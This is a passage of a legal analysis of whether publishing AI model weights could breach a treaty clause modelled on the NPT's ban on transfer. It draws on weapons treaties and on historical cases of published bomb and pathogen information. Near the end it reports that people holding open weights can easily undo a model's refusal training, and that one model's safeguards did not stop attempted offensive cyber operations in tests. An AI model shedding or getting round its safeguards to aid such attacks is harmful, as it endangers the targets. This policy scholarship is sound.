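The Vienna Convention, however, has no rule that doubts about a treaty's meaning should be resolved in favour of States' freedom. In a 2009 dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over navigation on the San Juan river, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) accepted that limits on sovereignty should not be presumed, but refused to give a treaty that did impose limits a narrow reading for that reason alone. The sample clause plainly limits what States may do with weights, so a general preference for freedom cannot justify reading "any recipient whatsoever" as "any recipient except the public".

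The point is stronger as a prediction. A government that wanted to keep publishing would probably announce its own reading of the clause and wait to see who objected. The United States did something similar in 1968. Hood found that it released its interpretation of Articles I and II eight days after the NPT opened for signature, when 56 States had already signed. Such a declaration doesn't bind other parties. But if several governments then published covered models and the rest didn't protest, their practice could establish an exception that isn't in the text. Governments' reactions to published weapon designs would be relevant evidence of how they might respond.

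On the wording alone, publishing weights that someone then downloads is probably a transfer. It is a weak defence that the publisher keeps a copy or doesn't know who downloads the file. A stated purpose of sharing, or later practice that tolerates releases, would be a stronger one.

### The same words in other treaties

Several weapons treaties use similar language, and two other instruments show how drafters can make it narrower or wider.

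| Instrument | Wording | If a State posts the forbidden file online |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Article III | "transfer to any recipient whatsoever, directly or indirectly" | Same result as the sample clause |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), Article I | "transfer, directly or indirectly, chemical weapons to anyone" | Same result, in plainer words |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017), Article 1 | The NPT's transfer wording, with separate bans on receiving and stationing | Same result |
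| Ottawa landmine convention (1997), Article 2 | Physical movement across a border, plus transfer of title and control | Probably no transfer if the publisher keeps its rights |
| EU Regulation 2021/821, Article 2 | Export includes "making available in an electronic form" | An export as soon as people outside the EU have access |

None of the first three treaties defines "transfer" or mentions publication. Under all three, the recipient can be anybody. The review conferences of the Biological Weapons Convention have agreed that Article III covers recipients at the international, national and sub-national levels, so a private group or a single person counts. The nuclear ban treaty separately bans stationing nuclear weapons in a party's territory. Its drafters would have had less reason to add that ban if they had been sure that "transfer" covered weapons still under foreign control, which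 suggests that the word may not cover them.

These treaties differ more in their bans on assistance. The biological convention forbids helping States, groups of States and international organisations, whereas the chemical convention and the nuclear ban treaty forbid helping "anyone". The sample clause follows the NPT and bans only assistance to States, so a release that helped a terrorist group but no government would break the clause only if it counted as a transfer.

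The biological and chemical conventions also define what they forbid partly by its purpose. A toxic chemical is not a chemical weapon if its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. A company can therefore ship chlorine to a water plant without transferring a chemical weapon. The sample clause, by contrast, usually covers a model because of its training computation, regardless of its intended use. Borrowing the conventions' transfer wording without their purpose test would make the AI clause stricter than either convention.

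The landmine convention is the best model for anyone who wants to protect publication. Under its definition, a transfer "involves, in addition to the physical movement" of mines into or out of a country, the transfer of title to them and control over them. A download abroad moves the weights and gives the downloader control over a copy. But a publisher that keeps its copyright and only licenses the file arguably transfers no title, which the definition also requires.

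The definition suits mines better than files. If a transfer must include passing title, a State could secretly send weights to a foreign army under a licence and say that it had transferred nothing. Downloads within the publisher's own country would also fall outside the definition, since nothing crosses a border. Drafters who wanted to protect publication would do better to write an express exception for it.

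The EU regulation, which controls exports of items with both civilian and military uses, goes furthest the other way. Its definition of export includes making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU's customs territory, even if nobody downloads it. The drafters evidently did not think that "transmission" alone clearly covered a file stored on a server, or at least chose to settle the matter explicitly. The consequence is milder, though, because an exporter normally has to apply for a licence, and the regulation has a separate exemption for material in the public domain.

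### Where the NPT's negotiators put information

The analysis so far has treated the weights as the forbidden object itself. If they are only information about how to make such an object, the NPT record suggests that publishing them would not fall under the ban on transfer.

Sharing information was an issue early in the negotiations. In 1960 Ireland persuaded the UN General Assembly to ask nuclear powers not to give up control of their weapons to other nations, and not to transmit "the information necessary for their manufacture". The United States abstained, which Shaker connects with American plans to share nuclear technology with allies. A year later the Assembly unanimously adopted a new version, known as the Irish Resolution, which called for a treaty containing both promises. The resolution dealt with controlling weapons and transmitting information in separate phrases.

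The Soviet draft of September 1965 also treated weapons and information separately. Paragraph 1 of its first article banned the transfer of weapons, and paragraph 2 banned the transmission of information that could help another State use them. The United States objected that the ban on information would stop it from training allied troops or planning with them. The final treaty omitted that ban, so Article I does not mention information.

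Despite the omission, a nuclear power may not hand over a bomb design, because the ban on assisting manufacture "in any way" is wide enough to cover blueprints. The American complaint concerned information about using weapons. A 1964 agreement that lets NATO members share atomic information shows how lawyers applied the division in practice. Shaker thought that the NPT did not affect the agreement as long as no weapons or control changed hands. J.H. Smith, a critic whom he cites, objected on the grounds of assistance. Smith considered the agreement too broad and inconsistent with the treaty because it could materially assist a nation willing to break its promise not to make nuclear weapons.

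Some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. Hood says that material from one or two governments counts as part of a negotiating record only if every negotiator had access to it and it shows a shared understanding. The American statement that "nuclear weapons" meant bombs and warheads may fail this test, because the United States shared it only with allies, the Soviet Union and a few key delegations. The Soviet draft was a public conference document, so every delegation could compare it with the final text. The Irish Resolution predates the drafting but had unanimous support, so it is good evidence of the circumstances in which States concluded the treaty.

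The negotiators also knew that information was spreading. VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019* (2019), from a Vienna research centre on disarmament, reports that many experts in the mid-1960s expected more States to acquire nuclear weapons as design information became more accessible. Yet the Irish resolutions referred to transmitting information to States without nuclear weapons, and the final text forbids assisting such States. These texts contain no sign that the negotiators considered general publication.

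A clause modelled on the treaty would therefore probably cover a weapon-like object under its ban on transfer and know-how under its ban on assistance. Drafters could change this by defining a covered model to include its weights.

### What a State must know to assist another

The difference matters because transfer and assistance probably require different states of mind. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, took the position in its 2001 articles on State responsibility that there is no general requirement of fault. Its commentary says that unless the particular duty includes a mental element, "it is only the act of a State that matters". The transfer limb has no words such as "knowingly" or "with intent". By contrast, the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 forbids a government to authorise a transfer if it "has knowledge" that the arms would be used in genocide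 or other listed crimes. So under the sample clause, a State that deliberately posted covered weights could not excuse itself by showing that it had meant only to help scientists.

The State must itself have transferred the weights. If a thief copies them from a government computer, the State has at most been careless. An official who publishes the file by mistake is a harder case, because the official's act is the State's act even though nobody intended a release. Egypt warned the NPT negotiators about transfer or assistance through omission, negligence or accident, but the final text does not address these cases.

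Assistance is more difficult. Read literally, "in any way to assist" would cover help that the giver never foresaw. Shaker observes that almost any nuclear assistance could be useful to a weapons programme, so on this reading a government that trained foreign reactor engineers in good faith would be in breach if one of them later worked on a bomb. Little would remain of the civil cooperation that Article IV promises. The neighbouring words "encourage" and "induce" also suggest a narrower reading, because they imply conduct aimed at somebody, and words in a list are usually interpreted in light of one another.

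The two superpowers seem to have considered purpose too. In explaining what would count as making a nuclear weapon, the United States said that facts showing an activity's purpose was to acquire one would tend to show a breach. Both governments also assumed that a non-nuclear State that helped another to build a bomb would be trying to develop one for itself. These statements make it likely that a tribunal would ask what the State knew and why it acted, though they don't make purpose a legal requirement for assistance.

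Under the general rule in Article 16 of the Commission's articles, a State is responsible for helping another to commit a wrongful act if it knows the circumstances of that act. According to the commentary, the help must also be given with a view to facilitating the act and must actually do so. In 2007 the ICJ found that Serbia was not complicit in the genocide at Srebrenica, because nobody had proved that the authorities in Belgrade were clearly aware, when they supplied aid, that genocide was about to take place or was under way. These rules concern help with another State's breach. They do not directly govern the sample clause, which forbids the help itself, even if the beneficiary has never joined the treaty.

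Requiring knowledge is probably the best middle position. Requiring a hostile purpose would let a State publish a working recipe for a covered model while knowing that a particular government was waiting for it. Requiring neither purpose nor knowledge would punish ordinary science. A tribunal would then have to decide how specific the knowledge must be. Any publisher knows that some foreign government may read what it posts, but a tribunal would probably want something closer to knowing that a named State lacks one training method and will use it within months.

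Publication would not by itself breach the assistance limb. The accuser would also need evidence of what the publisher knew and evidence that its help made a real difference to another State. If the weights are themselves a covered model, a State that downloads them has acquired one and the publisher has plainly helped, but in that case the transfer limb already applies.

### Upload or first download

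If publication breaches the ban on transfer, the breach could occur when the State uploads the file or when somebody first downloads it. Eric Stein's definition of control supports the earlier moment, because a working download link gives others enough access to take the file. Under that definition, the State loses control when it uploads the file, as it would if it left a warhead in an unlocked shed.

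The words "transfer to any recipient" favour treating the download, rather than the upload, as the moment of transfer. The ICJ drew a similar line in a 1997 case about dams on the Danube. Czechoslovakia had spent about a year building works to divert the river, contrary to a treaty with Hungary. The Court held that Czechoslovakia breached the treaty only when it diverted the water, because preparing a wrongful act is different from committing it. An upload that nobody has downloaded looks like preparation, and a State that noticed its mistake and removed the file in time would have a good defence.

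Uploading weights to somebody else's platform is different because the platform's owner is a company, which can be a recipient, and it now holds a complete copy that it may share with the public. The transfer has arguably happened before anyone downloads the weights. Without a further distinction, this reading would also cover a government that kept a secret model in a commercial data centre. The distinction would have to be that the data-centre company has no right to use or pass on the file and, if the government has encrypted it properly, no ability to do so either.

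For a popular model the interval may be only minutes, and the uploader's server logs would usually show when it ended. BitTorrent has no central log, so an accuser would need other proof that somebody had obtained a full copy. As long as the file stays up, each new download is arguably another transfer, and the State's duty to stop would require it to take the file down.

Drafters who wanted the upload alone to be a breach could borrow from copyright law. The WIPO Copyright Treaty of 1996 gives authors control over making their works available so that members of the public can reach them "from a place and at a time individually chosen by them". With similar wording in the sample clause, a breach could be proved without showing that anyone had downloaded the weights.

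## How have governments treated published weapon designs?

Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, the parties' practice counts in interpreting a treaty, so governments' reactions to published weapon information are evidence of what they think a non-transfer clause covers. The people in the cases below published or held information about weapons, not weapons themselves, so the cases mainly concern the assistance limb.

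| Case | Who published | What the government did | Treaty duty invoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth Report, 1945 | US government | Approved the release and threatened to punish further disclosure | None existed yet |
| Nth Country Experiment, 1964–67 | Nobody | Classified a design based on public sources | None |
| *The Progressive*, 1979 | American magazine | Won an injunction, then dropped the case | None, only non-proliferation policy |
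| Iraqi documents, 2006 | US government | Closed its own website | Apparently none |
| Tinner files, announced 2008 | Nobody | Swiss government shredded them | NPT |
| H5N1 papers, 2011–12 | Dutch and American scientists | Dutch government required an export licence, then granted it | Treaty parties discussed the research, but apparently nobody alleged a breach |

### The "born secret" rule

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published an official history of the project that had built the atomic bombs. The physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth had written it for General Leslie Groves, the project's military head. It described the secret sites at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford and explained the basic physics of a chain reaction.

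Senior officials discussed the release beforehand. JF Ptak Science Books' *Secretary of War Henry Stimson's Diary Entry for 1 August 1945* (2008) shows Stimson going over the draft with Groves and two advisers five days before the first bomb fell. In an article for the IAEA, Smyth later recalled that President Truman made the final decision. Smyth had meant to call the report "Atomic Bombs", but the first printed version omitted that title for secrecy.

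In his foreword to the *Smyth Report*, reproduced by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Groves wrote that military security prevented the full story from being told, but that the project's administrative history and the basic science could be released. He also warned that anyone who disclosed more without permission faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act. The government decided what to reveal and used its own criminal law to protect the rest. No treaty restricted that choice in 1945. The report had been public for almost 23 years when the NPT opened for signature.

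Congress soon made nuclear secrecy permanent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which a new Act replaced in 1954, created a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless the government declassifies them. Unlike most government secrets, which an official has to classify, these data are secret from the moment they exist, even if a private citizen works them out at home. Lawyers therefore call them "born secret" or "born classified". Goodale (1979) explained in *‘Born Classified’* that the government does not have to show that anyone classified the information or leaked it.

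The Nth Country Experiment followed this rule and had a strange result. From 1964 to 1967, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, tested whether a small country could design a nuclear bomb without access to secrets. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group at George Washington University, has published the declassified records. The laboratory assigned David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates in physics, and Robert Selden joined them a year later. They could read only unclassified literature, and they communicated with their supervisors in writing so that facial expressions would not give anything away.

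After about three person-years of work, they had a complete design. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the laboratory's report, told them it would have produced an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima.

The physicists' work was secret even though their sources were public. According to a record from the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, they needed high-level clearances because the Atomic Energy Act applied regardless of who had developed the information. The laboratory treated only their use of open sources and their success as unclassified. When the Department of Energy released the reports decades later, it blacked out the list of publications they had used.

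Dobson and Selden presented the results to officials in Washington. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which was then helping to negotiate the NPT, attended a briefing in December 1967. At least some American officials therefore knew that a talented team could design a bomb from published work, yet the treaty's final text does not mention publication. Their knowledge has little value for interpreting the treaty because the briefings were secret. Under Hood's test, material that other negotiators never saw does not show a shared understanding.

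The experiment also showed the limits of a design on paper. Frank doubted that a few stolen pages could pass on the knowledge needed to build a weapon. The laboratory estimated that facilities to make the nuclear material would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run. The National Security Archive still considers access to that material the greatest barrier to proliferation. Anyone who claimed that a published design had assisted another State would have to show what the design added to what that State could already do.

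### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the government used the born-secret rule against a publisher. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, he said all his information came from unclassified sources. On 27 February an editor sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials answered that parts were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine decided to publish anyway, and the government sued.

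Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked the article on 9 March and granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He acknowledged in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979) that he knew of no earlier American case in which a court had stopped a publication in this way. He accepted that building a hydrogen bomb takes advanced industry and many skilled scientists, but he thought the article could help a medium-sized country build one faster. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would damage press freedom, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear war.

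Warren also had to decide whether publishing counts as passing information to somebody. The Act forbade people to communicate, transmit or disclose Restricted Data to "any person", and he was convinced that this included printing it in a magazine. His interpretation offers some support for reading "any recipient whatsoever" to include the general public, but the sample clause uses only "transfer", which describes publication less naturally than "disclose" does.

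The Act's born-secret rule made the data secret automatically, but publishing it was an offence only if the publisher had "reason to believe" that it would be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage.

The Department of Energy's general counsel told the magazine that publishing the article would go against American non-proliferation efforts, and the Secretary of State told the court that it would increase the spread of hydrogen bombs. These government arguments concerned policy and national security. Warren based his decision on the Atomic Energy Act and the Constitution and did not cite the NPT, which had been in force for nine years.

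The case collapsed because the information was published elsewhere. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, described the bomb in a letter to Senator Charles Percy, and copies reached several newspapers. On 16 September the *Press Connection* in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter with a diagram. The Justice Department announced the next day that it would drop the case because there was no longer anything to protect. It threatened criminal charges but brought none. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dismissed the case on 1 October without ruling on the born-secret rule.

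If another country had complained under Article I of the NPT, the United States could have replied that a private magazine was responsible and that the government had sued to stop it. In 2006, the government published nuclear documents itself, so it could not have given that answer.

### The Iraqi documents

On 16 March 2006 the office of John Negroponte, the US Director of National Intelligence, began posting documents that American forces had captured in Iraq. The collection filled 48,000 boxes. According to newspaper reports reprinted in the USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal* (2006), Republican members of Congress had demanded the release, saying the public should be able to judge how dangerous Saddam Hussein's government had been. Critics suspected that they wanted to justify the 2003 invasion. David Kay, who had led the American search for Iraqi weapons, had opposed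 an earlier plan to publish the files.

The first warning came within weeks. Kerr reported in *Problems With Iraq, Weapons Persist* that Demetrius Perricos, the head of the United Nations inspection body for Iraq (UNMOVIC), told American officials in April that one document contained information about chemical weapons. An UNMOVIC spokesman later described its contents as "recipes" and "cookbooks". Negroponte's office removed the document about a week after the complaint. Perricos raised the problem with the UN Security Council in June (AFP, 2006).

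In September the site also began to post nuclear documents. Weapons experts told *The New York Times* that about a dozen of them amounted to a basic guide to building an atom bomb. Scientists at Livermore complained in October, and the government took down two papers, but an official said the complaint never reached senior management. On 2 November, after the newspaper asked about the material, Negroponte's office closed the whole site.

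The United States, a nuclear-weapon State, had itself made weapon information available to anyone with an internet connection, including other governments. American politicians discussed this as a national security failure. Fox News' *Iraq Document Web Site Shut After Report* quotes Nancy Pelosi, then the House Democratic leader, calling it "a serious security breach". Condoleezza Rice, the Secretary of State, said the government had removed the documents to protect the country from people who might want to attack it.

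Accounts differ on how the International Atomic Energy Agency responded. Two European diplomats said that the agency's head of safeguards had warned the American ambassador in late October, but the ambassador's spokesman denied it. An agency official told Kerr that inspectors had been worried but had not yet contacted the United States when the story broke. The reports describe a warning about dangerous documents and do not mention a treaty breach.

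No State or legal scholar appears to have called the release a breach of Article I, not even Iran, which had the strongest motive. On 3 November, the day after the site closed, Security Council members were discussing a draft resolution that would ban technical help for Iran's nuclear programme. The following April, at the UN Disarmament Commission, Iran's delegate gave examples of what he considered American violations of the NPT. The United Nations' *Scheduled to Conclude on 27 April, Session to Focus on Nuclear Disarmament* (2007) summarises them as a new nuclear weapons system, withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, nuclear cooperation with Israel and rejection of the test-ban treaty, and does not mention the website.

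Three weeks later, at a meeting to prepare for the next NPT review conference, Iran's ambassador named three major challenges to the treaty: slow disarmament, generous nuclear supplies to countries outside it, and growing limits on peaceful nuclear energy in developing countries (Soltanieh, 2007, *Statement by Iranian Ambassador Ali Asghar Soltanieh to the Preparatory Committee*). He did not include the publication of bomb documents.

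Kate Deere reviews compliance with Article I of the treaty in a chapter of Black-Branch and Fleck's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation in International Law* (2014). She discusses accusations against China, France and Russia, most of which concern nuclear materials, equipment or reactors. Her review of these accusations does not mention the Iraqi documents.

A complaint would have been difficult to win, though not absurd. The ban on transfer did not apply, because the documents were not bombs. Under the ban on assistance, an accuser would have needed to identify a non-nuclear-weapon State that the release had helped, and none has come to light. The evidence of knowledge was stronger, because government scientists had warned by October that some of the papers were dangerous, and most of the nuclear documents stayed online for about two more weeks. But those scientists seem to have warned of a general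 danger, without naming any government that was about to use the papers.

Experts also disagreed about how useful the documents were. Steven Aftergood, a specialist in government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, had searched the site and told *The Boston Globe* that he "was not very impressed". In *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site*, Aftergood (2006) added that the basics of building nuclear weapons had long been public. A European diplomat quoted by AFP thought the documents could save a bomb programme a lot of work. Both could be right, since a document that is useless to an advanced programme may still help a beginner.

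The chemical weapons document might have supported a stronger complaint under the Chemical Weapons Convention. That treaty forbids parties to assist "anyone", so an accuser would not have needed to identify a State that benefited. UNMOVIC, however, simply asked the United States to take the document down.

The United States had dealt with a similar problem in 2002. That January, according to Aftergood, *The New York Times* reported that the government was selling declassified papers on how to produce biological weapons. To correct the mistake, the government withdrew thousands of documents and again changed its own rules, with the White House issuing new guidance in March on protecting information about weapons of mass destruction.

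### The Swiss files

Of the governments in these cases, only Switzerland's relied on the NPT. In 2004 Swiss prosecutors began to investigate three engineers, Friedrich Tinner and his sons Marco and Urs. They suspected the Tinners of helping to supply Libya's nuclear weapons programme through the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's own programme. Crail reports in *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* that the seized files included digital copies of an advanced weapon design, probably from Pakistan. Members of the network may already have shared the design with others.

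The Swiss cabinet ordered the destruction of the files in November 2007 and kept the decision quiet until President Pascal Couchepin announced it on 23 May 2008. According to Expatica (2008), he said that the International Atomic Energy Agency had observed the destruction. Swissinfo's *Government confirms nuclear papers destroyed* reports him as saying that the NPT did not allow Switzerland to keep the files because terrorists or an unauthorised State might get hold of them.

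This reading of the treaty is surprisingly broad. Article II, which applies to Switzerland, bans seeking or receiving help to make nuclear weapons but does not mention designs. A government that bought a blueprint to use in a weapons programme would clearly be seeking help, but police who seize one from a suspected smuggler are collecting evidence.

Nobody seems to have concluded that Switzerland was in breach for the roughly three years it held the designs before destroying the files, or that any non-nuclear-weapon State was in breach in 2006 because its officials had downloaded the Iraqi documents. Both conclusions would be hard to avoid if merely holding a design were a breach.

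Couchepin may have had other reasons. Physics Today's *Swiss nuclear proliferation smuggling case had CIA link* (2008) summarises a *New York Times* report that the United States had urged Switzerland to destroy the files. Former American officials said the main aim was to hide the Tinners' relationship with the CIA. Dawn's *Dr Khan network suspect tipped off CIA* reports that a Swiss parliamentary panel criticised the destruction and saw no immediate danger to the country's security.

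The Swiss government still kept to its position when more copies turned up, and argued with its own courts over whether it could destroy those too. Solar Daily reports that the government defended its decision by citing security and the country's international commitments. If other governments adopted the Swiss view, an AI treaty with a receipt duty could make it risky for a State even to keep a downloaded model as evidence. But one government's disputed statement is weak support for that view, and it concerned keeping a secret design rather than publishing one.

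### The bird flu papers

The same conflict arose in biology in September 2011, when Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam announced that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which suggested that it might spread between people. A team in the United States had done similar work. An American advisory board at first recommended publishing both studies without the full details, but changed its position after the scientists revised their papers. Journals published both in 2012.

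The Dutch government had not expected the controversy. Officials saw an export licence as their only legal instrument, according to slides on the Dutch debate hosted by UNODA (2021). They held that Fouchier needed one to send his H5N1 manuscript abroad for publication. CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* quotes his reply that he would "never apply" for one. He eventually applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April 2012. If he had sent the manuscript without a licence, he could have faced up to six years in prison, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015).

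Erasmus challenged the licence requirement in court on principle, but in September 2013 a district court ruled that the government had been right to impose it. According to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, the court reasoned in part that exceptions to the export rules should be narrow and that scientists cannot decide for themselves whether their work counts as exempt basic research.

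An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in mid-2015. Arms Control Law gives the date as 15 July, while the slides hosted by UNODA give 22 June. The appeal court held that the lower court should not have decided the case, because Fouchier had already applied for and received the licence. Its judgment therefore left open whether a government may require a licence for a scientific paper.

The Biological Weapons Convention became part of the dispute because of fears that such studies could give governments or terrorists blueprints for biological weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Lifting the Moratorium on “Gain-of-Function” Scientific Research* (2013). Officials prepared a background paper, the convention's *Avian Flu* (2012), for a 2012 meeting of the parties. It covered the history of the research, three continuing technical disputes and earlier agreements among the parties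 that might be relevant. The parties could therefore discuss the studies formally, but none seems to have accused the Netherlands of a breach.

The Dutch government had formally approved the publication by granting the licence, so it was closer to being responsible for it than the United States was in the case of *The Progressive*. But the convention allows work with a peaceful purpose, as David Fidler explains in *Risky Research and Human Health*, a paper for the American Society of International Law. Fouchier said his study would help with surveillance, vaccines and antiviral drugs. The parties' silence may mean only that they accepted this purpose. The sample clause has no test of peaceful purpose, so the case offers little guidance on how governments would apply the clause.

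### How much silence can prove

Governments handled most of these disclosures through domestic secrecy law, export licensing or administrative decisions. They may still have thought an international duty applied, because weapons treaties often depend on national law. Resolution 1540, which the Security Council adopted in 2004 after the discovery of Khan's network, requires States to pass and enforce laws that keep weapons of mass destruction from non-State groups (Deere, in Black-Branch and Fleck). A government that controls the publication of dangerous research may therefore be carrying out an international duty.

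The absence of protest from other States is also hard to interpret. In its 2018 conclusions on how practice affects treaties, the International Law Commission said that silence may count as acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction. In the *Lotus* case, France argued that States rarely prosecuted foreign sailors after collisions at sea, and that this showed they had no right to. The Court answered that such restraint would matter only if States had felt legally bound to hold back. Similarly, a State that says nothing about a publication has not necessarily accepted that it was lawful.

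Governments had a good opportunity to protest against the 2006 release of the Iraqi documents. Newspapers around the world reported it, UN inspectors had already complained, and Iran was publicly accusing the United States of breaking the NPT. States have also raised questions of compliance in other cases. In 1994 a Pakistani laboratory bought from China about 5,000 ring magnets, which are parts for machines that enrich uranium. Deere reports that the United States decided against sanctions, partly because it had no evidence that the Chinese government had "wilfully aided or abetted" Pakistan's weapons programme. In 2015 Russia quoted Article I in its complaint about NATO's nuclear sharing. The lack of any similar complaint about the Iraqi documents suggests that governments did not see their publication as an obvious breach.

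The other States' silence has several other possible explanations. The United States removed the nuclear documents after they had been online for about two months at most, and it never claimed a right to publish them, so other States had no continuing conduct to stop and no legal claim to answer. Deere also finds that the nuclear-weapon States generally avoid openly accusing one another of breaking Article I. A public complaint could also have done harm by confirming to anyone with a copy that the documents were worth studying. Silence would be much stronger evidence of acceptance if a government published a covered model, defended the release as lawful and left the files online.

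For these reasons, the record does not show that the NPT's parties agreed to exempt publication, which an interpreter would need to establish under Article 31. It does suggest that governments don't automatically regard published weapon information as a treaty breach. The record is much less relevant to publishing a weapon itself, because a working warhead cannot be put online. Its relevance to AI therefore depends partly on whether model weights are more like a weapon or a design.

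## Are model weights closer to a weapon or to its design?

### The competing comparisons

Like a weapon design, a file of weights is information. Anyone can copy it at almost no cost, it does nothing until it is loaded onto suitable hardware, and most people who download one have peaceful uses for it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone. If weights are a kind of design, publishing them is comparable to publishing the Smyth Report or the hydrogen bomb article in *The Progressive*.

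On the other hand, weights can be used as they are, whereas a bomb design leaves most of the work still to do. The young physicists at Livermore completed a design cheaply, but plants to make the nuclear material would have cost far more. In AI the main expense is training, which produces the weights. In that respect weights resemble fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium at the core of a bomb, more than a blueprint.

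A third view is that the nuclear comparison fails altogether because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy. Hatz attributes this view to several writers, including Kaushik, Klyman and Piliero, and Sepasspour. Hatz also describes proposals that treat AI chips as the counterpart of fissile material, because chips are physical objects with few suppliers. According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues (2024) adopt the logic of controlling chips but warn that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine hardware controls.

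Chip controls mainly limit who can train a model, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips. A country that lacks the chips to train a model may still be able to download published weights and run them, which is impossible with enriched uranium.

The general-purpose objection is a good reason not to copy a nuclear treaty wholesale, but it doesn't establish whether weights are closer to a weapon or to its design. Article I of the NPT bans the transfer of "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons, and this includes a device meant for digging a canal. Such a device was still a device, not information, even though its purpose was peaceful. But peaceful nuclear explosions were always rare, while peaceful use of AI models is the norm, so the same rule would block far more peaceful use if applied to weights.

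### What it takes to run a large open model

Kimi K3 shows how much a downloader still has to provide. At two bytes each, its 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 5.6 terabytes. Compressing them to half a byte each reduces that to about 1.4 terabytes, still far too much for a home computer, as 问舟 (2026) points out in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. K3 is a "mixture of experts" model, which sends each token through only 16 of its 896 sub-networks, or experts, but the operator has to keep all of them in fast memory.

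Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. The Chinese technology writer 快刀青衣 (2026) estimated in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* that this hardware costs more than 17 million yuan (well over $2 million) and draws nearly 45 kilowatts. The writer compared the release to a three-star restaurant giving away the recipe for its best dish, which requires 64 professional stoves.

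Smaller installations also work. The chip maker AMD ran K3 on eight of its data-centre chips. *Kimi K3* (2026), a set of instructions from the widely used open-source software project vLLM, includes a version for two servers of Nvidia H200 chips. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes one user's system of this kind. One software package that failed had a memory bug, but another package worked. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but calculates about as fast, so this system would be right at the limit of 16 H100s below which the MIRI agreement leaves chips unmonitored.

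The recipe comparison is also misleading about what Moonshot gave away. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. People who download such a model get the finished model without the recipe. They still need hardware to run it, and they could not train another one from what they have.

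Weights don't become a design because they need hardware to run, either. A warhead needs a missile or an aircraft to reach its target, yet on the American reading the NPT's ban covers only bombs and warheads, not the vehicles that deliver them. AI chips are sold commercially and can run any model. A government or large company can buy or rent enough of them to run K3, although few households could.

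People who don't own the hardware to run an open-weight model can pay a hosting company for each use. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the cost of one long attempt at a simulated cyberattack. At advertised prices, an attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI used other hosting companies for the open models, so its actual costs may have differed.

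### Safeguards, and why nobody can recall a release

The monitoring and bans that protect a hosted service don't cover downloaded copies, so the main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. AISI reports that people with the weights can often reverse that training easily. Refusals also did little to impede AISI's own tests of open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, but not persistently enough to prevent the evaluation.

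AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, reached a similar result with Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations during the tests.

A developer can instead try to keep the dangerous skill out of the model. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from two stages of training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of the announcement, reports that the model's score on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws fell only from 90.5 to 81.0 per cent. General programming skill probably accounts for much of what remained. Removing that skill without making the model worse for ordinary users would be hard.

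Because a developer can't control copies that people have already downloaded, AISI describes the risk from releasing a highly cyber-capable model as persistent and irreversible. Permanence is also part of the appeal for legitimate users, because a hospital that builds a service on downloaded weights knows that the supplier can't change or discontinue them.

Weights are more like a design than a weapon in that nobody can take them back once they are published. Governments can return or dismantle warheads, and in the 1990s Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent their Soviet ones back to Russia. The American government gave up its case against *The Progressive* because information can't be returned in this way. But unlike a design, a published model is a finished product, so its permanence makes a mistaken release worse.

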